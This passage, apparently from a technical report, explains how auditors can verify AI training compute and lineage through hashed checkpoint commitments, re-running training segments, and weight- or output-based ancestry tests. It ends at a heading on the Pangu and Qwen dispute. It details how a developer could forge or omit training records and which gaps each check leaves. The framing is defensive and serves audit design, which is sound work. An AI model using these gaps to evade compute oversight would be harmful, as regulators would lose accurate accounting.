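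Suppose a run saves checkpoints A, B and C at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The prediction error then jumps, so the engineers restart from B and save D when the run reaches step 30,000 again. Every 10,000 steps take 50,000 GPU-hours. The record for D lists B as its parent, so D has 150,000 GPU-hours of ancestral compute, which excludes the 50,000 used between B and C.

This example uses three-digit hashes to keep the numbers small. It combines two hashes, x and y, by taking the last three digits of 31x + 17y. A real hash function is far harder to manipulate.

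| Item | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Records A, B, C, D | | 412, 087, 655, 230 |
| A and B joined | 31 × 412 + 17 × 87 = 14,251 | 251 |
| C and D joined | 31 × 655 + 17 × 230 = 24,215 | 215 |
| Root | 31 × 251 + 17 × 215 = 11,436 | 436 |

The developer publishes only the root, 436. If it later swapped records C and D, the root would be 286. If it instead altered the GPU-hours in record D, changing the record's hash to 231, the root would be 725.

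To prove what the record for D contained, the developer gives the auditor that record and two hashes, 655 and 251. The auditor hashes the record to get 230, joins 655 and 230 to get 215, and joins 251 and 215 to get 436. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other records, but can tell from 655 that another record sits next to D's, so a developer that wanted to hide checkpoint C would have to explain that hash.

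With 7,776 checkpoints, such a proof needs only 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training, also includes each item's position in its hash to fix the order explicitly.

A root covers only the records that exist when the developer calculates it, so a long run needs a new root at regular intervals. If each root also includes the previous one, the developer can't replace an early part of the history without changing every later root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses such a chain for individual training steps.

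### Which systems record ancestry and compute

Software developers already sign records of how they build programs, and in-toto is a framework for doing this. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement that identifies files by their hashes and attaches a claim of a stated type. The claim could be about a parent checkpoint or GPU-hours, but the format requires neither.

SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, defines a record of how a build platform produced a file. The record's list of dependencies could include the parent checkpoint, but even at the highest build level SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness. The record has optional fields for start and finish times but none for the number of chips, so it can supply only the duration, one of the four factors in the hardware-based estimate. A developer could add the others as extension fields. SLSA also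 advises against listing every intermediate file, which is sensible for software but would leave out most checkpoints.

The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing protects the released files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the publisher signs a list of the files and their hashes. A user can then confirm who published the model and that nobody has altered it. Fields for training data and hardware were only planned when they wrote.

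AIBoMGen, a prototype training platform, comes closer to what an auditor needs. It writes a signed bill of materials, or list of ingredients, for every job (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026). This record contains hashes of the dataset, the base model and the outputs, along with the settings and some measurements of resource use. The platform itself observes the training, so the developer doesn't write the record. Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, which was 3 percent of the shortest training time and less than 0.2 percent of the longest.

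Those jobs lasted between 13 seconds and 4 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so the test shows little about files of several terabytes. The platform runs only approved TensorFlow workflows, because a user who could run any code might falsify the record. It signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge records for every customer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping keys in secure hardware and eventually giving each organization its own. In a compute audit, however, a developer that controlled its own key could sign a false record without the platform's help.

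*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to a model's weights. Hashing all the weights each time would be slow, so the system multiplies them by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result. It adds each update to a signed chain and repeats a random sample of updates to check them. For a model with two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

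| System | What it covers | Parent checkpoint | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement | Any claim about files | Only if the claim includes it | Only if the claim includes it |
| SLSA build record | One build | Optional, as a dependency | Start and finish times, both optional |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Released files | No | No |
| AIBoMGen | One training job | Yes, as the hash of the base model | Resource measurements, but no total in FLOP |
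| Training Witnesses | Every update in a run | Yes, the state before and after each update | Number of updates |

The number of updates multiplied by the tokens per batch would give D, the number of training tokens, in the formula 6ND. But AIBoMGen and Training Witnesses each cover one job or run at a time, and a released model may descend from many. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatically linking records into a full lineage to future work.

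### Adoption in 2026

Most signing protects finished models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. It signs them after training, just before publication. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated model signing. The signing tool's October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labeled "alpha".

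Build records are more established for ordinary software than for AI models. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has created them by default since July 2025 for projects that use its automated publishing. A talk scheduled for OpenSSF's October conference (OpenSSF, 2026) described AI models as still outside SLSA and in-toto, with fragmented lineage and training histories that people could alter undetected.

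*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft standard that would link signed records from the training data to each output. It is one person's proposal and has not been adopted.

A model's signature often doesn't cover the file people use, because many run a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision and therefore has a different hash. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to recreate its files exactly. In a trial on four collections, they could not reproduce any files of the most common type from the published information. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. An auditor who wants to match a released file to a checkpoint should therefore ask for the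 conversion settings as well as the checkpoint.

### Integrity and truth

All of these tools protect a record's integrity, meaning that it has not changed since someone made it, but they do not establish that the record was true. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the same point about software, where a stored hash shows that a file hasn't changed but not that it was ever the right file.

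In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision package. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came through the project's normal release process and had valid signed build records. The records correctly identified the process, even though it was producing malicious software. They still let investigators tell these releases apart from a later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen password-like token and which had no such records.

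A dishonest developer can do more than those attackers because it writes the records itself. In the four-checkpoint example, it could enter 50,000 GPU-hours for a stretch that took 80,000, and the root would still be valid. It could hash files of random numbers and describe them as checkpoints from training that never took place. It could also leave C out before building the tree, and an auditor who saw only A, B and D would find nothing wrong. SLSA acknowledges this limit for software. Its guarantees depend on trust in the build platform, and it does not address malicious producers. If a developer owns its cluster and runs the recording platform, an outside auditor has little reason to trust the platform more than the developer.

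Accurate checkpoint records may still describe a model other than the one being checked. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) propose in *SciCheck* that developers publish one Merkle root for each epoch (a pass through the training data) and that a few randomly chosen segments be re-run. They note that their protocol doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run, so someone could commit to the checkpoints of one run and submit the model from another. Checking that the weights at the end of each segment have the same hash as those at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted model, would prevent this. The check needs only the stored hashes, so it works even if the developer has deleted most of the checkpoint files.

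A developer could also prepare several versions of its history, timestamp a root for each, and later reveal only the most convenient one. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the developer to record all roots in one numbered public log under its name.

### Committing before the outcome is known

A developer that signs its records only after training can first choose which runs to mention. It has less freedom to choose if it must commit to each run before knowing the result.

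Suppose a regulator requires a timestamped launch record for each run, listing the parent checkpoint, the settings and the planned number of chips, and accepts a released model only if every run in its lineage has one. A developer starting ten candidate branches can't yet tell which will be best, so it has to register all ten to be sure it can release the best one. The other nine remain in the log, and the auditor can ask what happened to them and how much compute they used.

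SciCheck works partly this way. Researchers post a full specification of each candidate run before training, and the ledger keeps every specification along with the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues tested the checks on models with at most about 500,000 parameters, but didn't implement the ledger. SciCheck also lets researchers explore freely before posting a candidate and doesn't require them to record that exploration.

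Launch records would have a similar gap, because a developer never intends to release the weights from an ablation and so risks nothing by leaving it unregistered. The records would be better evidence of discarded branches than of total development compute. The auditor would still need to compare them with the whole cluster's chip-hours to determine that total.

An auditor could also use a launch record to catch a developer that trained weights in secret and logged them as random. The record would need to include the random seed, the number from which the program generates its starting weights. The auditor could then regenerate those weights and compare them with the first checkpoint, using almost no compute.

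### Confidentiality and engineering costs

A root reveals no weights, data or settings. This matters because developers may object that publishing anything about an unfinished model helps competitors. However, a competitor could guess the contents of a short record. If a record contained only a step count and GPU-hours, someone could hash every plausible combination until one matched. The usual solution, described in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), is to add a secret random number to the record before hashing it.

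The timing of the roots could still reveal when a run started or stopped. A developer could avoid this by publishing one root every day, whether or not it had trained anything. The developer would have to open some records during an audit, but the auditor can add up GPU-hours and follow parent hashes without seeing any weights. Testing whether the training took place requires much more access.

Hashing huge checkpoint files need not slow training down, because large runs already split each checkpoint across many machines, which could hash their shares while the chips continue training. If 2,000 machines shared the 5.6 terabytes, each would have 2.8 gigabytes to hash, which takes about three seconds at one gigabyte per second. Recording and checking every update takes much more compute. At the 19 percent overhead that Liu and Sharma measured, it would have added about 530,000 GPU-hours to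 DeepSeek-V3's reported 2.8 million.

When a run resumes on a different number of machines, the program may divide the same weights into different files, which changes the file hashes even though the model is identical. Developers can avoid false alarms by hashing the weights in a fixed order and format, regardless of how the machines store them.

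## Re-running parts of a training run to test its record

A developer can hash and sign a false training record as easily as a true one. An auditor can check whether a record is true by repeating some of the training. The same starting checkpoint, data and settings should produce nearly the same weights, and an invented record is unlikely to pass that test. Researchers call this proof-of-learning.

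### How the check works

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed re-running parts of a training run to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check training done on other people's computers. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. It also records which data went into each batch, a hash of that data, and the settings at every step. The developer then signs and publishes an encrypted copy of the record so that it can't secretly change the record later.

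An auditor with access to the record then takes five steps:

1. Test the starting weights. If the developer describes them as random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If they came from another model, that model needs a verified record of its own.
2. Choose some segments.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, and check the data for that segment against the recorded hash.
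4. Repeat the segment's training steps in the recorded order.
5. Compare the resulting weights with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

The test in step 1 is sensitive. It detected that weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps on one image classifier and after a single step on another.

The repeated segment passes if

distance between repeated weights and recorded weights ≤ δ

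where δ is the tolerance. One common distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. Jia and colleagues choose δ so that

largest error in honest repetition < δ < distance between two unrelated models

Unrelated models here are two models of the same design that started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) instead divides the error by how far the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the recorded and repeated training. If the weights moved 10 units in both and ended 0.2 units apart, the result is 0.02. This makes segments easier to compare, because weights usually move further early in training than late.

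### Why honest repetition is inexact

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation with decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

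A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and the order in which it combines them can vary even on the same machine with the same software. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two causes. Some operations add the parts to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Software may also time several algorithms for the same calculation and use the fastest, which can differ from one run to the next.

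These differences start small but grow, because each step builds on the weights from the previous one. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order. The two sets of final weights were 96 percent as far apart as those of unrelated models. Repeating a single step produced a difference of only 0.1 percent on the same measure. Segments therefore have to be short enough that these differences stay well below the tolerance.

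Some newer systems avoid the problem, such as DeepSeek-V4's training software, which produces exactly the same bits every time, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). That may still not help an auditor with different machines, because GPU generations round differently inside their matrix units, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. *OPEN-1B* (2026) addresses this difference with a tool for auditing any step of one model's pretraining on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers.

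If re-running a segment reproduces it exactly, the auditor can compare hashes without allowing a tolerance. The developer can then delete the checkpoint at the end of the segment, unless another check starts from it. But making runs exactly repeatable can slow the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* describes one approach that fixes the order of additions, which reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 percent.

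### How many segments to repeat

Jia and colleagues re-run the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect a false record's largest errors to be there. Choosing segments at random instead lets the auditor calculate the chance of catching a false record.

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and a false segment always fails when the auditor repeats it. One random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f. All k draws miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so:

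chance of catching the false record = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 percent of the segments are false and the auditor re-runs 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95.4 percent. In a run of 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 takes 0.6 percent of the original compute. For DeepSeek-V3's reported pretraining, that would be about 16,000 GPU-hours, or about eight hours on all 2,048 of the original chips.

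The number of draws needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If 1 percent of the segments were false, the auditor would need 299 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and re-running them would take 3 percent of the compute in this example. If a single segment out of 10,000 were false, 60 draws would find it only 0.6 percent of the time.

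The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict which segments will be drawn. Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing segments with a random number generated only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger.

Until the segments to re-run are drawn, the developer has to keep every checkpoint, which can take tens of thousands of terabytes for a large model. SciCheck, designed by Nguyen and colleagues, reduces this storage by drawing segments after each pass through the data, so the developer can delete the checkpoints that aren't needed. In their tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A large language model may be trained on most of its data only once, so its developer would need more frequent draws, perhaps daily. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so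 that the developer can't use past draws to predict future ones.

### Applying the check to large training runs

Proof-of-learning was meant to stop people from falsely claiming to have trained a model. Catching a developer that wants to evade a legal limit is harder, because it may be willing to use extra compute to hide what it did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers this problem. It defines a training transcript as a run's settings, ordered data and checkpoints, and proposes linking transcripts to the chips used for training.

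Under this proposal, software built into each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, once every ten days on average in the worked example. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript leading to each set of weights the inspectors found. For a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 770 a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Shavit left open how to verify a transcript securely against a developer with so much time and money.

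Researchers have shown that records forged with less compute than honest training takes could pass early proof-of-learning schemes. Later schemes therefore leave the developer fewer choices and check more of the record. Choi and colleagues calculate the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing even one bit of the data changes both, so the developer can't choose them to suit a false record.

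They also developed a test that takes little enough compute for an auditor to apply it to every segment. Just after training on a piece of text, a model briefly fits that text better than other text. If a checkpoint came from training on the declared data, its prediction error on that data should be unusually low compared with its error on text held out from training. The auditor measures this on 1 percent of each segment's data. This test and the check on the data order together take about 1.3 percent of the original training compute.

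Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also used published checkpoints from three Pythia models, the largest of which had a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. When they skipped some of a segment's declared data, the test could distinguish even small omissions from honest training.

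The test did not detect undeclared data that Choi and colleagues added, because an auditor can't test text that the developer never mentions. This is a serious gap in a compute audit, since a developer near a threshold has a reason to hide extra training and no reason to exaggerate it. The added data made the weights move unusually far in the affected segments, and re-running those segments exposed the difference. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in only a few segments would still go undetected.

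### Two designs from 2026

*OVIG* describes a check for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model. After training, the provider commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle root, and a committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals of the training. Using the same batch of data, the committee then calculates gradients, the numbers used to update each weight, for both the weights from its re-run and the recorded weights, and compares the two sets.

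The permitted differences are based on honest re-runs on ten models of GPU, with a safety factor of three. Separate limits apply to small, typical and large differences, because a single overall distance could hide a deviation in a few weights.

The tests covered the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The protocol rejected every interval in which the provider had used only nine-tenths of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly calculated at lower precision or altered the data. Using smaller batches matters most for counting compute, because it removes about a tenth of the work. The team also tested a provider that knew the rules and tried to steer the model toward chosen answers. Comparing weights let more of this manipulation through as the intervals grew longer, but comparing gradients blocked it at every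 length tested, up to 2,000 steps.

Checking 5 percent of a million-step run would add an estimated 14.3 percent to its compute, with five committee members each repeating the chosen intervals. At 2,000 steps per interval, the committee would check 25 of 500 intervals, and would detect a record with 5 percent of its intervals false about 73 percent of the time. *OVIG* relies on deterrence for the remaining cases, since a provider that fails the check loses a deposit. The compute estimate is for fine-tuning 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, so it is a poor guide to the overhead for a whole frontier model.

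Honest providers can also fail these checks. Checks that reused the permitted differences for another dataset rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals, though the rate was 0.1 percent or less in most other cases. Even at 0.1 percent, an honest record would fail at least one of 60 checks about 6 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed check, preferably on other machines, before accusing anyone.

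SciCheck, from November 2026, adds a statistical screen in which the verifier trains a reference model and compares its training statistics, such as the size and consistency of the gradients, with those the developer reports. The verifier then re-runs ten segments of 50 steps each. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three small networks that classified physics data, told cats from dogs, and reconstructed handwritten digits.

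SciCheck rejected every run with tampered gradients or corrupted labels, along with 0 to 4.4 percent of honest runs. None of the statistical methods could tell partly invented runs from honest ones, so catching them depended on re-running. The results roughly matched the sampling formula:

| Share of the run invented | Most that should pass, by the formula | Passed the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 49% |
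| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49 percent, came from the cat-and-dog network, mostly because the verifier happened not to draw the invented segments. But in one case it drew a partly invented segment and still accepted it. The developer had trained 35 of that segment's 50 steps, which gave an error of 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. Tolerances for that network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, on a scale where a segment with no training scores 1. The formula's assumption that false segments always fail is therefore unsafe when honest errors are large.

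Verification with SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the verifier has to train the reference model. That would be infeasible for a large language model. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, so an auditor could skip the statistical screen and lose little. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to pass the re-run.

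### What a passed check shows about compute

If 60 randomly chosen segments all pass, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the declared chain is false. For a chain of equal segments totaling 10²⁵ FLOP, this supports an estimate of at least 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ancestral compute. The auditor must also check that the segments form one continuous run ending at the released model.

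The same 60 checks do not support a maximum, because one false segment could conceal any amount of undeclared training. To rule that out, the auditor would need to test every segment somehow, such as by measuring how far the weights moved, and re-run the suspicious ones.

A model with several ancestors needs a verified record for each, so the chance that an entirely honest lineage passes is the product of the chances for each record. If each honest record passes 99 percent of the time, a lineage of five runs passes about 95 percent of the time.

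Re-running confirms the number of steps and the computation in each, which together give the compute in FLOP. It does not confirm GPU-hours, because the auditor's machines may be faster or slower than the originals, and the weights are the same whether the original chips ran efficiently or sat idle between steps.

Re-running parts of a training run does not test development compute. A developer that omits the discarded checkpoint C from the earlier four-checkpoint example will pass every re-run, and the re-runs will not reveal the 50,000 GPU-hours used to reach it. Ablations, sweeps and abandoned runs also go undetected because they are not in the chain. Shavit similarly points out that companies that voluntarily publish hashed transcripts would not prove that they hadn't trained other models.

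The random snapshots in Shavit's proposal would help with this. If an inspector found a chip holding weights from an abandoned run, the developer would need a transcript for that run as well. Without such snapshots, re-running can still verify work, which compute accounting then subtracts from a cluster's total.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts become its training data, so the developer can't commit to the data before training starts. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to this kind of training, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

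A developer could still record each attempt and its score, and an auditor could repeat the weight updates from those records. But that would leave out the compute used to generate the attempts, which was the larger part for Olmo 3.

Regenerating the attempts is difficult because a tiny rounding difference can change one token, and all the text after it may then differ. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model in which changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation altered the length of some answers by thousands of tokens.

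The auditor could instead feed the recorded attempts through the saved checkpoint and check whether it gives their tokens reasonable probabilities. Reasonable probabilities would show that the model could have written the attempts, and the auditor could use their length to estimate the minimum compute needed to generate them. This check would not reveal attempts that the developer generated and discarded. The European Commission's reasoning about rejected synthetic samples suggests that the compute for those attempts could count too.

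### Protecting weights and data during the check

A developer that submits to a re-run has to hand over code, data and weights. Jia and colleagues limit how much data is exposed by having the developer publish hashes first and then reveal only the data for the chosen segments. If 60 of 10,000 segments are chosen and training makes one pass through the data, the developer reveals 0.6 percent of the dataset. But the developer also has to hand over full checkpoints for every chosen segment, and a checkpoint from late in training may be almost as valuable as the finished model. *OVIG* offers no privacy during audits.

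Shavit proposes running the check on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first give the auditor only hashes, then load the matching files inside the cluster, and only the result would leave it. The cluster needs hardware that can reproduce the training, which may be hard to arrange if the developer uses unusual or proprietary chips. Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor could then choose one of these shorter segments, and the process could repeat until a segment was small enough to re-run independently.

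Cryptography can hide the weights completely, but current methods do not prove how much compute training used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Producing the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof concerns how the finished model performs on texts that the auditor chooses, and the computation needed to produce it does not depend on the number of training steps.

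## Testing a model's ancestry from its weights

Re-running training requires the developer's records, but an auditor can compare the weights of two finished models without them. The comparison can reveal a parent the developer did not declare. Wang, Ma and colleagues, who designed a test called GhostSpec, report that some developers claim to have trained a model themselves when it clearly derives from a public one. The compute used to train the public model is then missing from the new model's ancestral compute.

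*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face's sharing site have no documented parent. Some of these presumably have no parent, but the site also doesn't verify the parents listed for the others.

### Why weights keep traces of their starting point

Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

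A model's random starting weights determine which arrangement it gets. Training moves the weights in directions that reduce the prediction error, and switching arrangements leaves the error unchanged, so training doesn't push the model from one arrangement to another. Two models that start from different random weights will almost never share an arrangement, even if they train on the same data.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give a mathematical version of this argument. It holds exactly only for some update rules and with perfect arithmetic, but they still found clear traces in models trained on trillions of further tokens with a common update rule outside that group. They also trained four small models, one for each combination of two sets of starting weights and two datasets. Their test matched the models with the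 same starting weights and found no significant link between the others.

Two models can match without sharing any training, which creates a problem for counting compute. *SeedPrints* describes traces of the random seed that exist before training begins. If a company reuses a seed for two models of the same design, an auditor could mistake one for the other's parent.

### Comparing a model with independent ones

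The false-positive rate of an ancestry test is the share of unrelated model pairs that it wrongly classifies as related. To keep this rate low, an auditor has to know how similar unrelated models usually are.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measure this directly. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Inside a block, one matrix spreads these numbers over many hidden units and another brings them back. The test multiplies the two:

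M = W_out × W_in

Reordering the hidden units changes both matrices but not their product, so a developer can't hide a model's origin that way. Training makes the diagonal of M stand out in nearly every model, related or not, so the test subtracts the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), that average is −4, and the result has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1).

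The test compares what is left, block by block, and averages the results into a score. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The auditor then scores the reference model against several models known to be independent, and calls the suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them. With n comparable independent models, an unrelated suspect would score highest with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

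Thakur and Khoury tried this on Llama 2, using three known descendants and seven independently trained models of the same design. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. According to the paper's text, all seven independent models scored below 0.00005, but its table lists one of them, OpenLLaMA, at 0.0004. Either way, the independent models scored far below the descendants. With only seven independent models, though, the test can guarantee only that its false-positive rate is at most 12.5 percent. An auditor would need 99 to guarantee 1 percent.

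In a controlled experiment with models of about 30 million weights, 21 related pairs scored at least 0.855 and 24 unrelated pairs at most 0.004. The related models included fine-tuned, quantized and pruned copies (pruning sets the smallest weights to zero). The unrelated models included three distilled students trained from fresh weights, which scored 0.002 on average. All 45 pairs came from three original models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent pairs would be.

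The score does not measure how much training a model inherited. The fine-tuned copies inherited three passes through the data and added one, so about a quarter of their compute was new. They averaged 0.980, while the pruned copies, which added no training, averaged 0.937. Swapping the two models gives the same score, so it can't show which one is the parent. The score also works only when both models have the same number of layers and the same width.

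### Identifying parents and merges

An auditor who has no particular parent in mind can use modelDNA, which compares a model with 37 known base models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. The positions it samples depend only on each matrix's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape.

The tool combines four kinds of evidence, including the direct similarity of the sampled weights and the spread of the weights in each layer, into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 unresolved. It also assigns each model one of eight verdicts, from exact copy to no match. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent. The tool ranked the right parent first every time and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons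 between unrelated models.

The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge. If a weight is 0.50 in one parent, 0.70 in the other and 0.56 in the merged model, the first parent contributed 70 percent and the second 30 percent. The tool fits the proportions to about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix. For Monarch-7B, whose creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

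It still labeled the Monarch result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The proportions also depend on which candidates the auditor supplies. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent and supplied the model's grandparents instead, the tool assigned 44 percent to one of them. For ancestral compute, the list of parents matters more than the proportions, because a parent's compute counts in full even if its share is small.

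A model may be derived from another even when a test finds no match. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model made by stacking layers from the 32-layer Mistral 7B, because it doesn't compare models of different depths. Zhang and Goldstein's test does, and it correctly identified SOLAR's layers as Mistral's first 24 followed by its last 24. Methods that always pick the closest known model would report a parent even for a model that has none. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method, assigning each model to the most similar base on a list.

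### Tests that use a model's outputs

If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders can't compare weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test ancestry from outputs. It works because language models memorize examples seen later in training slightly better than earlier ones.

The tester needs the suspected parent's training examples in the order they were used. The tester measures the probability that the suspected descendant assigns to each example, then checks whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. If the parent's developer shuffled the data randomly and the suspected descendant is independent of that training run, any correlation between an example's position and its probability is due to chance.

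The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is about one standard deviation from zero, which could easily happen by chance. With a million examples, the same correlation is ten standard deviations from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was about 10⁻⁸ or less. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation for one Pythia model, which says the model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The model had almost certainly learned from the version with duplicates.

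The test is much weaker if the tester has only text the model generated. In one trial, Kuditipudi and colleagues used the order of Pythia's first 100,000 training steps and treated the remaining 43,000 as someone else's fine-tuning. Even with 19 million tokens of text from the final model, they found no significant link. An auditor relying on that result would have missed an ancestor that accounted for 70 percent of the training steps.

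A positive result from outputs also doesn't prove that a model inherited weights. A student model that learned from the parent's outputs is not independent of the parent's training run, so it could in principle show the same correlation. General similarity of outputs is even weaker evidence. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the words to which models gave the highest probability after 250 prompts. Overlap was higher between independently trained models that had learned from identical data (0.48) than between fine-tuned models and their parents (0.39). Correcting for common vocabulary nearly closed the gap but did not reverse it.

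### How the tests limit false positives

Some tests report a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would score at least as high. If the p-values are valid, an auditor who accepts only matches with a p-value below 0.01 will have a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes how to compute exact p-values from weights, and Kuditipudi and colleagues compute them from the training order.

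Zhang and Goldstein calculate theirs from the two models' embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each token. They find the rotation that best lines up the tables and measure how closely it resembles a simple reordering of the columns. If c is that measure and n is the number of columns, then approximately:

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! allows for all possible reorderings. For a small Qwen model with 896 columns, the formula provides no evidence until c exceeds about 102. Zhang and Goldstein deleted this model's embedding table and trained a new one with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test did not detect the relationship. After 12 billion, c was 325.9 and p was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, which makes a chance match far less likely than somebody having compared the wrong files.

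Other developers measure their tests' errors on pairs of models whose relationship they already know. The test in *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs.

| Test | What it compares | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Output probabilities and training order | Exact, if the data was randomly shuffled |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights | Exact p-values |
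| Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | Calculated, assuming unrelated tables line up at random |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | 1/(n + 1) at best, with n independent models |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Sampled weights | No guarantee; 0 errors in 107 comparisons |
| Zeng et al. | Weights | No guarantee; 0 errors in 90 comparisons |

A test that makes no errors in 107 comparisons could still have a true error rate of up to 2.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the uncertainty here is larger because the same models appear in many of the pairs. Small error rates also add up when an auditor searches for an unknown parent. If each comparison had a 1 percent chance of a false match and the errors were independent, an original model would falsely match at least one of 37 candidates 31 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore set a stricter threshold for a search than for checking one declared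 parent.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

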